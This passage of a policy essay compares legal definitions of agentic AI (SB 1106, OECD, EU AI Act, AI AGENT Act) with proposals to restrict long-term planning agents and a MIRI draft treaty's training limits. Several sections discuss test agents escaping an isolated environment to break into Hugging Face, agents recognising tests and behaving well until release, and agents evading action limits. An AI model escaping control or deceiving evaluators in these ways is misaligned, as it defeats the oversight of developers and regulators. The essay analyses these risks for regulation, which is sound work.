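Suppose a developer uses RL to train a model to repair software, then never changes its parameters. A customer runs the model in four ways. The table shows whether each wording would probably classify the system as agentic AI in each case.

| How the customer runs the model | June text | CAIDP | Committee's suggestion | July text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
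| It answers typed questions, with no tools or network | No | No | No | No |
| It repairs a program on a sealed computer by running its own commands | Doubtful | No | Yes | Yes |
| It does the same work with internet access | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Several copies divide the work between them, with internet access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The training is identical in every row. A base model trained only to predict text could also meet the July definition if it could plan well enough. Qin and colleagues' base models fixed some software bugs over many steps once scaffolding ran their commands, so there is a good argument that those systems were agentic only while they were connected to a command line.

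This makes the definition hard to use in a limit on training. If a later statute required a licence to "train agentic artificial intelligence" and borrowed the July wording, its scope would depend on the meaning of "can". If "can" covers only what a system is able to do as installed, many training runs would need no licence, because a model has no tools until somebody connects them. RL with live tools might be an exception, because the model already acts through software while it trains. If "can" includes what a model could do once connected, training nearly any capable language model would require a licence, even a base model.

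The statute could instead cover training "intended for use in agentic AI". This wording would work for a run devoted to software repair, but developers intend a general base model for almost every use, including agentic ones. It would also cover Scientist AI's Predictor if its developers meant to put it inside an agentic system to check the agent's proposed actions.

Developers can also be wrong about what a system has access to. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). An inspector relying on the environment's design would probably have recorded that the agents could not reach outside systems.

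### The argument for defining AI by what it does

The committee's analysis makes a general argument that counts against most definitions of predictive training. It says an umbrella term like "agentic AI" should be simple enough for a business or a court to tell whether a law applies without studying how a system was designed. The term should also be broad, because a definition limited to one type of model, training process or output may miss future systems that pose the same problem. A durable definition therefore "focuses on what a system does, rather than how it does it". Legislators can narrow a broad term for one statute more easily than they can widen a narrow term that other statutes have already adopted.

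The strongest legal objection to defining an exemption by training is that the definition could miss some methods and become outdated as methods change. A limit that named reinforcement learning would miss direct preference optimization (DPO), and it might miss a developer who trains a model on its own outputs after filtering for the successful ones. Even within reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's formula for updating its models changed within a year.

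A rule on training has to apply before there is any behaviour to observe. SB 1106 dealt mainly with systems that state agencies used or might buy, and people can observe those systems at work. A developer who needs to know whether a training run is legal before it starts has only code, data and a plan. If legislators fear that training could give a model goals that it hides during tests, observing the finished model may not show whether it has them.

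Food law regulates both the finished product and how it is made. Inspectors test milk for bacteria, and many countries also require dairies to heat it, commonly to 72°C for 15 seconds. A dairy can follow the heating rule before it has any finished milk to test. The comparison also exposes a weakness in the reply, because scientists know well what heat does to bacteria, but there is much less evidence that a particular training objective gives a model lasting goals.

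A regulator could apply a functional definition during training by testing the copies of a model that developers save along the way, and halt the run if one began to act as an agent. This would be a useful safeguard, but the developer still wouldn't know at the start whether it would be allowed to finish the run. The tests could also miss agentic behaviour, since Qin and colleagues found that the format of a log alone can hide most of a base model's ability.

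A drafter can follow part of the committee's advice when writing a rule on training. Developers could try to evade a ban on "reinforcement learning" by renaming the technique. A rule that no output may be reinforced because of its effects on the world should last longer, because it describes what the training process does, whichever algorithm the developer chooses. It isn't simple in the committee's sense, though, since somebody has to trace the training signal to apply it.

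### The OECD's two definitions

The OECD's February 2026 paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* collects the features that existing definitions mention most often. It also distinguishes "AI agent" from "agentic AI", terms that people tend to use interchangeably. As the California committee quotes the paper, an AI agent perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, uses tools as needed to achieve specific goals, and adapts to changing inputs. "Agentic AI" generally means several coordinated agents that divide tasks and pursue complex objectives over long periods with minimal human supervision.

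Under these definitions, the software-repair model becomes an AI agent when the customer gives it a command line, but it becomes part of agentic AI only when several copies share the work. CAIDP's requirement of multiple coordinated agents closely matches this definition of agentic AI. The emphasis on extended periods also resembles long-term planning agents, which some researchers want to restrict directly.

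The OECD's distinction is reasonable as a description of how people use the words, but it would be a poor basis for limits on agents, because one program with access to a power station could be far more dangerous than twenty coordinated programs that arrange meetings. The definition of an AI agent also comes close to covering a thermostat that learns by trial and error, since it senses the temperature, acts on the room and adapts to achieve a goal.

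### Agents as representatives in the AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's proposed federal law on consumer agents uses "agent" more as a lawyer would. The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that his office released in June 2026, would let people use AI agents of their choice on online platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. Davis Wright Tremaine reported that it was pending in the Senate Commerce Committee.

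The draft defines a "custodial user agent" as a "software-based agent" that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform on the user's behalf. The authorisation must be transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. The draft doesn't define "software-based agent". A one-page summary by Senator Mark Warner's office describes an AI agent as a system that perceives its environment and makes decisions with minimal human oversight to pursue a defined goal, but the draft's list of definitions doesn't include this description.

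Whether software is a custodial user agent therefore depends mostly on its relationship with a user. If a shopper revokes her permission, the program is no longer her custodial user agent, even though the program and its underlying model haven't changed. A program that nobody authorised doesn't qualify, however much harm it does. The definition also doesn't require machine learning, so a short script that renews a subscription according to fixed rules might qualify.

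The definition in Senator Warner's draft makes sense for a consumer law. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) describes the draft as consumer protection for online commerce, concerned with competition and with agents that secretly serve a platform. The draft forbids an agent to benefit at its user's expense or to act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. Those duties require a user, and a model in training doesn't have one yet, so the definition can't be reused in a limit on training.

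Goodman also identifies a practical problem for any law that judges agents by conduct. The draft requires real-time records of what an agent does for its user, but a regulator who suspects disloyalty also needs to know why the agent did it. Goodman says that reliable explanations of this kind are not yet available, and that it may be hard to tell whether an agent honestly misunderstood what its user wanted or was serving its provider. Training is easier to inspect in this respect, because the code shows which outputs earned a reward, even if it doesn't show what the model learned from it.

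### Agents under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats an agent as an AI system like any other. Its definition of an AI system mentions "varying levels of autonomy" and "explicit or implicit objectives", but it doesn't require planning, tools or a series of actions. The rules for systems depend largely on their intended purpose, so software that screens job applicants can face strict duties, while an agent that books meeting rooms may face almost none even if it acts more independently. The separate rules for general-purpose models depend on the models' range of abilities.

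Osmond and Jego (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that this approach suits agents badly. An agent works in a loop in which it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again, so its developer can't list the steps in advance. A company could also put a freely available model in such a loop and connect it to a live database. In their view, it is then unclear who is responsible under the Act, because the Act divides responsibility between the provider that develops a system and the deployer that uses it.

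The point about unforeseen steps is a good one. An agent meant to book flights might write and run a program along the way, and a regulator couldn't predict that from the agent's stated purpose. The point about responsibility is overstated, because under Article 25 of the Act, a company that changes an AI system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The one-third test for companies that modify general-purpose models has a clearer gap, because building a loop around a model uses no training compute.

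### Whether legal definitions confuse capability with architecture

In *Mind the Gap*, published in March 2026, Osmond and Jego examined eleven legal instruments and policy frameworks, including the EU AI Act, the OECD's principles, and guidance from the UK, Singapore and New Zealand, and compared their wording with what six AI developers publish about agents. They found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. They mainly criticize the instruments for confusing a model's capability with the architecture of the system around it.

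They illustrate this with the G7's principles for "the most advanced" models. They argue that a huge model that only writes text has "zero agency", while a smaller, older model running in a loop with permission to change a database is highly agentic. Regulators should therefore look at system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), access permissions, isolation from other systems, and the code that runs the loop.

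The table of four set-ups supports them on one point, since changing the software around a model can change its legal status even if its training stays the same. But the model matters too. Xiao and colleagues made GLM-4.5 a better agent by training it on only 78 records. "Zero agency" is also too strong a claim for a law concerned with unwanted goals. In the coin-toss test by Marks and colleagues, the post-trained Claude model showed consistent preferences while only completing a sentence.

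The word "confuse" is also unfair to some of the instruments. The G7 decided that advanced models deserved the most scrutiny, and a government worried about dangerous knowledge has good reason to do the same, whether or not the models act by themselves. The criticism mostly does not apply to Cabaldon's July text, which came three months after the survey, because it requires both the ability to pursue goals independently and a means of acting.

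Osmond and Jego's objection to the definition used by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog for its own institutions, is more convincing. The Supervisor reserves "agentic AI" for a system that coordinates several agents, but Osmond and Jego argue that one model with tools and a goal is already agentic. The same objection applies equally to CAIDP's definition and to any law that borrowed the OECD's.

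Their own proposed definition, drawn from the developers' documents, describes an agentic system as one that pursues goals through multistep actions while "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails". This wording is a serious flaw because, taken literally, it would exclude any agent that broke out of its guardrails, including the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

None of these definitions refers to the training objective. The June text of SB 1106 comes closest, with a phrase about modifying an AI's behaviour "based on outcomes", which could almost describe reinforcement learning. But the phrase only describes what a system's methods "may include", and it concerns what the finished system can do. Both versions of the bill would have placed the definition in a section of California's Civil Code that already defines what it means to "train" a generative AI system. That definition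 includes testing, validating and fine-tuning, but it doesn't mention the training objective either.

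## Proposals to restrict systems that plan over long horizons

SB 1106 would have defined agents without restricting them. Two years earlier, *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a paper in *Science*, argued that governments should forbid developers to build "sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. Yoshua Bengio, who later proposed Scientist AI, co-wrote the paper with four other researchers.

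Michael Cohen discussed the proposal in a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington. The host gave the paper's definition of a long-term planning agent (LTPA): an "algorithm designed to produce plans" that prefers one plan to another when it expects the first to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon". A program that compares business strategies by expected ten-year profit would meet this definition, but one that only forecasts profits would not, because it doesn't rank plans. Cohen's main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning on rewards that arrive long after its actions. The definition doesn't mention training, however, so a program that searches through plans by fixed rules could also qualify.

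### Why testing might not reveal the danger

Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced RL system has a strong incentive to remove human control if it gets the opportunity, because people can withhold its reward or switch it off. They extend the argument to long-term planning agents (LTPAs), since a system is more likely to achieve almost any long-term goal if nobody can interrupt it.

A regulator can't safely test whether a system would try to escape by giving it a real chance, because it might succeed. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), an announcement from the Berkeley centre where Cohen worked, presents this as the central dilemma. The regulator could offer a fake chance inside a sealed environment, but that works only if the system can't tell the difference. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new system would try to escape. If the test exposes 90% of such systems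 and never fails a safe one, a system that passes has about a 2% chance of being dangerous. If the dangerous systems recognise the test and behave well until release, the chance stays at 20%.

Cohen adds that a test could work on every existing system for years, with hundreds of papers to support it, and then fail on the first system that recognises it as a test. His argument is convincing for tests of behaviour but weaker for evidence from code and training records, which don't depend on the system's cooperation.

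The argument about reward is more open to dispute. *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, mentions the objection that models trained by RL may not end up aiming at reward, in which case they might not try to seize control of it. But a system with a different long-term goal could have the same reason to behave well during a test, so the objection doesn't show that such tests are reliable.

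Cohen accepts that some LTPAs would be "not only benign but magnificent". He wants to ban LTPAs because nobody knows how to build benign ones reliably, and he would relax the ban as the science improved.

### Imitators, chatbots and controlled resources

In the interview, Cohen says he would "give a pass" to systems that purely imitate humans. He argues that even a perfect imitator produces output about as competent as the person it imitates, although predicting that person may require superhuman ability. He also accepts that retraining might redirect that hidden ability towards another goal.

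Cohen classes chatbots trained with RLHF as reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones", because most of their ability comes from imitating text. His exemption for pure imitators therefore doesn't cover them, but they may still fall outside the definition of a long-term planning agent (LTPA) because standard RLHF rewards a single reply. Noam Kolt, a legal scholar and one of Cohen's co-authors, also distinguishes agents from models that only produce text. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *AI agents pose new governance challenges* quotes him as attributing the distinctive risks of agents to "their ability to take actions in pursuit of goals".

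Cohen's description of chatbots quickly became outdated. DeepSeek published R1 months after the interview, and developers now use RL on long software tasks. Developers also train some base models on records produced by RL agents. A model that imitates such an agent could acquire abilities that no human has, so Cohen's reason for trusting models that imitate people doesn't apply to it.

A large predictor could qualify as an imitator and still count as one of "the resources required to build" an LTPA, because developers usually build agents by further training a base model. A developer could object that no particular base model is *required*, since a company with enough chips could train another. But the same is true of nearly every component, and Cohen's point about retraining is a good reason to control access to powerful imitators.

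Cohen and colleagues propose both mandatory reporting and controls on production, which would undercut an exemption for predictive AI to different degrees. A duty to report a predictor would still let its developer train it, but a licence requirement could prevent training that the exemption allows. The exemption should therefore free predictors from production limits but keep duties to report them, protect them from theft and withhold them from anyone building a prohibited agent.

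### What "designed to" covers

"Designed to" could refer to the developer's intentions or to how the software works. If it refers to intentions, a company could train a capable agent and record that it was studying language. If it refers to the software, an inspector could check whether the code compares plans by their expected results, or whether training rewards whole sequences of actions for what they achieve.

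The second reading is easier to enforce, but it could miss a base model that learned from text how to plan, since nothing in the model's code compares plans. This reading would cover a program that uses a predictor to estimate how likely each of 100 strategies is to succeed over ten years and then carries out the best one, but the predictor alone would not count as an LTPA.

### How far ahead is "long"

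*Agent Design Space*, a chapter section from an AI textbook, measures a planning horizon in stages. Its example is a doctor who plans to run a test and then treat the patient, which makes two stages. It calls an agent that looks only one stage ahead "greedy or myopic".

Many RL programs also use a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Training maximises the expected value of

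$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots$$

where r₀ is the immediate reward and each later term is one step further away. If γ is 0.9, a reward 50 steps away keeps 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of its weight. If γ is 0.999, it keeps about 95%. A statute could call a run long-horizon if a reward 50 steps away keeps more than 1% of its weight, which would allow discount factors up to about 0.91. An inspector could find the number in the code.

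The discount factor applies to each step, but steps have no fixed length. A trading program that acts once a second with a discount factor of 0.999 gives half weight to rewards about 12 minutes away. An investment program that acts once a month with a factor of 0.9 gives half weight to rewards more than six months away. The proposed rule would restrict the first program and exempt the second, although the second plans much further ahead.

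A developer could also cancel the discount by changing the rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, multiplying a reward at step 50 by 194 restores its full weight. A developer could also avoid the rule by using Jiang and colleagues' reward model, which predicts the later results of a single reply. The law would have to require measuring how much the final training signal depends on later events, wherever in the software that dependence is introduced.

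Calendar time doesn't solve the problem either, because an episode can be short while the plan it produces is long:

| Training run | Time the episode takes | Steps before the reward | Future the plan covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero solves a mathematics problem | Minutes | Up to 65,536 tokens, or one answer | None |
| A model writes a 30-year business plan and a grader scores it | Minutes | Thousands of tokens, or one answer | 30 years |
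| A program makes monthly investments using ten years of old prices | Seconds | 120 decisions | Ten years |

The model in the second row is the hardest to classify. The LTPA definition refers to the horizon over which a plan serves its goal, so it might cover the model however short the episode is. But the model was trained to write plans that the grader approves of, and it may not prefer them for their results over 30 years. If a simulator ran each plan through 30 imaginary years and rewarded the model for the final profit, the case for calling it an LTPA would be much stronger, even if the simulation took a second.

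Cohen has designed an agent that uses this difference. It works in a sealed room with a person and earns reward only during the current episode. When the person presses a button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens. The agent may understand how its advice will affect the world for decades, but nothing that happens after the person leaves can change its reward. It could therefore write a 30-year plan without an incentive to take control of anything outside the room, though it would still have one to make the plan look better than it is.

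If a law is meant to prevent escape, the period over which a system is rewarded matters more than the period its plans cover. If the law is meant to prevent misuse, the length of the plans matters too, because a person could carry out a dangerous long-term plan written by a system that is rewarded only over a short period. Cohen's design also assumes that the agent cares only about reward, but if the objection from Hear This Idea is right, a model trained in short episodes could still acquire a goal that lasts beyond them.

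### Who decides what is "sufficiently capable"

Cohen and colleagues, quoted in Osogami's *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), suggest that regulators treat a system as dangerously capable if its developer trained it with enough resources that it *might* have dangerous abilities. Regulators would then not have to prove that a system could escape, but they would still need a number for the threshold. Osogami notes that Cohen and colleagues don't give one, and that training compute is the only specific criterion they offer.

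In the interview, Cohen suggests a safe level of "10 to the 20 something" FLOP, then says it may be "10 to the 30 something". That range is far too wide for a criminal ban. By Osogami's estimate, Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under a limit of 10²⁵, a similar model would be presumed dangerous if it met the rest of the definition, while a limit of 10³⁰ would not affect it. A legislature could let an agency set and revise the limit. The agency could start, as Cohen proposes, with a list of dangerous abilities and estimates of the training needed to produce them.

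He also accepts that the ban would stop some harmless systems, because he doubts that anyone will soon be able to separate them precisely from the dangerous ones. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) shares his concern and treats the proposal as a serious one, but does not adopt the ban. It advises developers of agents to use "great caution", which leaves the decision to them.

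### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

A planning horizon has no formal role in the next proposal. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would regulate systems according to how many of three properties they have: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Intelligence here means matching human experts at the tasks a system does best. The strictest duties apply where all three are strong:

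| Strong in | Duty before training | Duty before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | None | None |
| One | None | Depends on risk and use |
| Two | Register with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm |
| Above 10²⁷ FLOP in training, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

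Developers of systems with all three properties would also face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. A developer could be held to ordinary liability instead by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, used little computation, or was safe and controllable.

This arrangement protects narrow predictors without mentioning prediction. Aguirre lists AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as strong in intelligence but not in generality or autonomy, so its developers would have no duties before training. A predictor that can answer expert questions in many fields is a more difficult case.

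Such a predictor's treatment depends on its autonomy. Aguirre calls a system passive only if it has very little ability to act or to complete complex tasks without direct human control, "even under modest modification". He calls autonomy strong if people can *easily* make the system perform tasks with many steps. He cites GPT-4 as a system without strong autonomy, but Qin and colleagues' scaffolding let newer base models repair software without changing their parameters. Software that repeatedly prompted Scientist AI to predict an agent's next action might also count as a modest modification. If it did, a successful Scientist AI would have all three properties and need approval before training.

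Aguirre acknowledges that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous. He suggests either limiting the system's ability to plan or training an "oracle" to avoid questions about what to do. The second suggestion would rule out much of what doctors and engineers want from a predictor. A developer could instead try to prove that its system was safe, but Bengio and colleagues' theorem would be only part of that case because it doesn't cover deliberate misuse.

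The phrase "modest modification" would prevent a company from calling a model passive just because nobody had connected it to tools yet, a problem that SB 1106 left open. However, the developer would have to predict before training how easily others could modify the finished model. In a related approach, *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes measuring and controlling agency separately from intelligence.

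Aguirre's method of counting computation closes the EU's gap on distillation, because it includes all the computation used to train a teacher model in the student model's total. But the cap doesn't distinguish predictors from agents, so it would prohibit even a pure predictor above 10²⁷ FLOP.

### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

Osogami, a researcher at IBM, agrees with Cohen and colleagues about the danger of long-term planning agents but thinks training compute is an inadequate way to identify them. Many systems reason better when they use more computation after training, for example by searching through thousands of possible plans, and this doesn't add to their training compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes a related problem for regulators as AI development moves beyond large pretraining runs, which were relatively easy to track and gave rough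 warning of what a new model would be able to do.

A limit on computation during use has its own problems, according to Osogami. Researchers know less about how this computation affects ability, and an agent can store the results of one search for use in another. Several people can also run the same search independently. If each of 100 independent searches has a 1% chance of finding a dangerous loophole, the chance that at least one finds it is about 63%. An agent that keeps learning can also retrain itself to do in one step what once took a long search.

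Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take before a person intervenes. Regulators would allow sequences of T actions once they had enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carried very low risk. The developer or deployer would submit a list of permitted actions, a maximum sequence length and the safety evidence. The limit could count only actions with effects outside the system, such as sending a command to other software, and not the tokens an agent writes while thinking.

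Under this rule, a predictor such as Scientist AI would take at most one counted action if it answered a question and then waited for a person, however much it computed first. The law would restrict training only when a model acts on outside systems while it learns, so predictive training wouldn't need an exemption. For the same reason, the law would do little to stop a developer from training a model that had acquired dangerous goals.

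Gathering the evidence would be much harder than stating the rule. With ten possible actions, there are 100,000 sequences of five actions and 10²⁰ sequences of twenty, which is too many to test. Even if a regulator tested only a sample, it would need about three million runs without an accident to be 95% confident that the accident rate was below one in a million. Osogami warns that an agent might behave well until a chosen date after its release, and such an agent would pass every run. His proposal relies on the kind of testing that Cohen and colleagues distrust, although a short limit would give a deceptive agent less room to act on a plan.

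The limit's effectiveness also depends on what happens when the agent reaches it. Osogami expects careful human supervision at that point, but a busy employee could repeatedly approve another 50 actions with one click. He suggests that the agent could count its own actions and shut itself down, but that would be a weak safeguard against the agents most likely to evade it. He would count the actions of agents that work together jointly, but he has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. An agent could also use its last permitted action to start an ordinary program that sends messages or moves money for a year. That program isn't an agent, so the law would have to specify whether its actions count towards the limit.

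## A draft treaty that defines training by stage, scale and approved technique

Aguirre would prohibit training above 10²⁷ FLOP. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, sets its cap a thousand times lower. The draft also sets separate limits for different stages of training and lists approved techniques. An exemption for predictive AI could use either the stage limits or the list.

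In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a draft treaty as an example for the United States and China to build on, with other countries joining later. They define superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The definitions in Article II don't include "agent" or "predictor".

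### Stages and limits

Article II defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (RL) and self-play. Pre-training is the run that first optimises the parameters on large datasets to learn general patterns, "prior to any task- or domain-specific adaptation". Post-training is any run after that. Further training of an AI that existed before the treaty took effect also counts as post-training, whatever the training objective.

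Article IV prohibits post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP and all runs above 10²⁴. Of the runs it permits, only those above 10²² need approval and monitoring. By the formula 6PD (six times parameters times training tokens), 10²⁴ FLOP would train a 20-billion-parameter model on about 8 trillion tokens. Scher and colleagues set the cap slightly below what was used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took 3 × 10²⁴. They estimate that a run of 10²² would take about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000, so a hobbyist is unlikely to reach that level by accident.

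### A line that depends on order

The definition of pre-training includes "reinforcement-based optimization when performed before such adaptation", meaning before the model is adapted to a task. RL done after that adaptation is limited to 10²³ FLOP, while the same RL done earlier may fall under the limit of 10²⁴. Read literally, the definitions therefore give developers a reason to do their RL early, though the draft does not state this as an aim. The table applies this reading to four invented cases.

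| Training | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New model: 6 × 10²³ FLOP of next-token prediction, then chat fine-tuning, then 3 × 10²³ of RL | The RL is post-training | RL prohibited |
| New model: the same prediction and RL in one initial run on a broad mix of problems, then chat fine-tuning | The RL is arguably pre-training | Allowed if inspectors approve |
| Model from 2024: 2 × 10²³ FLOP of next-token prediction on recent scientific papers | Post-training | Prohibited |
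| Any model: 10²¹ FLOP of RL on operating a computer | Either | No approval needed |

The treaty would forbid the update on scientific papers, which is purely predictive training, but would not require anyone to report the small RL run, which trains an agent.

An inspector could object that the early RL is already "task-specific adaptation" because it trains a model to repair software, so pre-training ended when the RL began. That argument works for RL on a single kind of task, but it is much weaker for RL on thousands of kinds of problems, or for a method like RLP, which rewards a model for thoughts that improve its predictions of ordinary text.

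Scher and colleagues explain that the lower limit has a different purpose, which is to cover models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. A treaty can't stop people from using those models, but it might stop them from making large modifications. A rule based on order serves that sensible aim fairly well, but applying the same definition to new models causes problems.

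A single limit on a model's total training compute would remove the advantage of doing RL early. It would also settle whether several post-training runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each count separately, which Article II leaves open. But it would still count compute used for prediction the same as compute used for RL.

### Computation spent on generating data

The draft lists data generation among the "methods used to create frontier models", so inspectors could ask how a developer made its data. It is less clear whether the computation used to generate that data counts towards the limits. Generating training text doesn't optimise any model's parameters, so it seems to fall outside the definition of a training run. The EU, by contrast, counts most private data generation towards its higher threshold. Text generation during RL probably does count under the draft, because it is part of a process that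 optimises parameters.

This would favour developers who filter a model's outputs and train on the successes. Suppose a model with 10 billion parameters writes eight answers of 10,000 tokens to each problem. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on one takes about 6. RL that trains on all eight answers uses 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per problem, including generation, so a developer reaches the post-training limit after about 16 million problems. A developer who generates the same eight answers but trains only on two correct ones uses 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per problem on training. That developer can use 83 million problems if generation doesn't count towards the limit, or 36 million if it does.

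The treaty could require developers to count all computation used to generate data for a run, including data they discard. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives a general reason for closing such gaps: AI progress depends on compute, algorithms and data, so a lasting halt has to cover all three, or progress in one will offset limits on another.

### The list of approved techniques

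Above 10²² FLOP, developers could use only techniques on an "AI Technique Whitelist". The treaty's articles leave the contents of the list to a new Coalition Technical Body, which would maintain it under an Executive Council. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto.

Before such a run starts, the developer would have to submit all the training code and data for it and an estimate of the FLOP it would use. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would check that the code used only listed techniques, and both would have to approve the run in writing. The CTB could approve some small changes in advance, ask for saved copies of the model during training, and pause the run if it saw worrying abilities or behaviour.

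This approach suits a predictive exemption much better than California's definition of agentic AI does, because the developer gets an answer before training starts. The inspectors would also see most of the evidence needed to apply the consequence test, which is whether training reinforces any output because of its effects on the world. They could trace the training signal through the code and look for agent records in the data.

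The strict approval rule seems to be a late addition. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version that accompanies a book on superintelligence, had no whitelist. It treated 30 days of silence from the treaty's agency as approval, unless the agency asked for more time. That would have helped developers of harmless predictors, but an overworked agency could have approved a run by default without examining it.

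The whitelist is meant to keep out new training methods, because their use would suggest that somebody had done prohibited research. It isn't designed to separate predictors from agents, so the CTB could list ordinary RL, which is well known, and leave out the unfamiliar methods that Scientist AI needs. To work as an exemption for predictive AI, the list would have to include predictive methods and either omit agentic ones or allow them only in smaller runs.

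### Carve-outs for safe activities

The CTB could also grant carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. A carve-out could allow a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption that the CTB will approve a smaller run. The Council could veto any carve-out.

A self-driving car chooses actions for their expected results, so it is an agent in the usual technical sense. Scher and colleagues are willing to allow it because it does one job. Article VIII, which restricts research, makes a similar distinction. It allows work on specific applications, including scientific discovery, as long as the work doesn't advance general cognitive abilities, but restricts new methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to train.

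Scientist AI fits badly into this scheme. It has no goals, but it is supposed to answer questions in every field of science, and building it requires new training methods. The Research Controls division of the CTB could classify work on those methods as "controlled", which would let LawZero continue under monitoring, or as "prohibited", which would force it to stop. An exemption for predictive training would therefore need a matching sentence in Article VIII to allow the research needed to develop the exempted methods.

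### A sample entry for predictive training

The following whitelist entry is an illustration and does not come from the MIRI draft:

> A developer may use predictive training, meaning training whose objective measures only error in predicting recorded data, if:
>
> (a) nothing in the objective, the data or the choice between saved versions of the model rewards an output for its effects on people, or on files and software that the model can alter;
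>
> (b) no score used to keep, remove or weight training examples rewards an output for such effects;
>
> (c) the developer did not collect, generate or select examples to teach a system to act; and
>
> (d) the developer discloses the source of all data that it generated or obtained from an AI system, and supplies the selection code, the rejected outputs and their scores.

This entry would permit a technique without raising any limit, so a predictor trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would still be illegal. A carve-out could allow larger predictors: "The CTB may authorise predictive training of up to 10²⁵ FLOP if the developer protects the model from theft and nobody trains it further without new approval."

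The carve-out needs the condition on further training. Without it, a company could train a very capable predictor under the carve-out and then turn it into a better agent over a weekend without telling anyone. Even for a model with a trillion parameters, one pass over Xiao and colleagues' 78 agent records would take only 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1/500 of the level at which monitoring starts. The carve-out would also need a separate rule about deployment.

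### Testing the entry on filtered data

Suppose a company has a model attempt a million software repairs, editing files and reading test results as it works. The company keeps the attempts that pass a final test and trains the model on them with the ordinary next-token loss. This method, called expert iteration, has much the same effect as reinforcement learning.

A whitelist entry that listed only "next-token prediction" would permit this run, but the sample entry excludes it under two conditions. Under condition (b), the pass mark counts as a reward, and it depends on changes the model made to files. Condition (c) also applies, because the company generated the records to teach a model to repair software.

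Suppose the model writes solutions to algebra problems, and a program keeps those whose final answer matches an answer key. The entry would permit training on the kept solutions, because the score doesn't depend on any effect outside the text and solving an equation isn't acting in the ordinary sense. Yet RL on the same problems would teach nearly the same thing. A government that only wants to restrict systems that act on the world could accept that result, but one that fears long-range planning of any kind would have to limit the entry to data that nobody selected for correct answers.

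The entry wrongly allows a third version, in which the company asks the finished repair model to explain a million existing programs, then trains a new model on every explanation. The company hasn't filtered anything, and explanations aren't records of action. Condition (d) would reveal where the text came from, but the entry doesn't allow refusal on that basis. A condition that any model supplying the data was itself trained under the entry would fix this, with an exception for restating or translating a named source.

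Condition (d) is also necessary because of how Article IV is worded. Its phrase "all training code" might not cover a filtering script that the company ran months earlier on other computers. The CTB could ask for more documents, but it would first have to suspect that the script existed.

### Why the draft counts computation

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training according to what the finished model can do. They limit computation instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas FLOP are fairly easy to define and measure. The same reasoning supports defining a predictive exemption by the training signal, which inspectors can examine in advance, rather than by the model's later behaviour.

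The draft treaty also removes the need to prove what a developer intended. Under Article II, anyone who develops AI without the CTB's authorisation and in violation of Article IV's limits "shall be assumed" to be trying to create superintelligence. A developer therefore can't plead innocent intent, as they could under Cohen and colleagues' phrase "designed to".

The presumption could produce absurd results, such as treating a weather service as pursuing superintelligence because it trained a forecasting model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP without obtaining a carve-out. Its country could then face sanctions or, as a last resort, cyber or military action under Article XII. The country could explain itself under Article XI, but Article II doesn't say that evidence of a harmless purpose would defeat the presumption. It is also unclear whether a run of 5 × 10²² FLOP that used an unlisted technique would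 violate a "limit" or only break a rule about methods.

A predictive exemption could use a gentler presumption, under which training above 10²² FLOP counts as agentic unless the developer shows that it qualifies for the exemption. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, who holds the code and the data. The weather service could easily meet that burden.

### Wording from arms control

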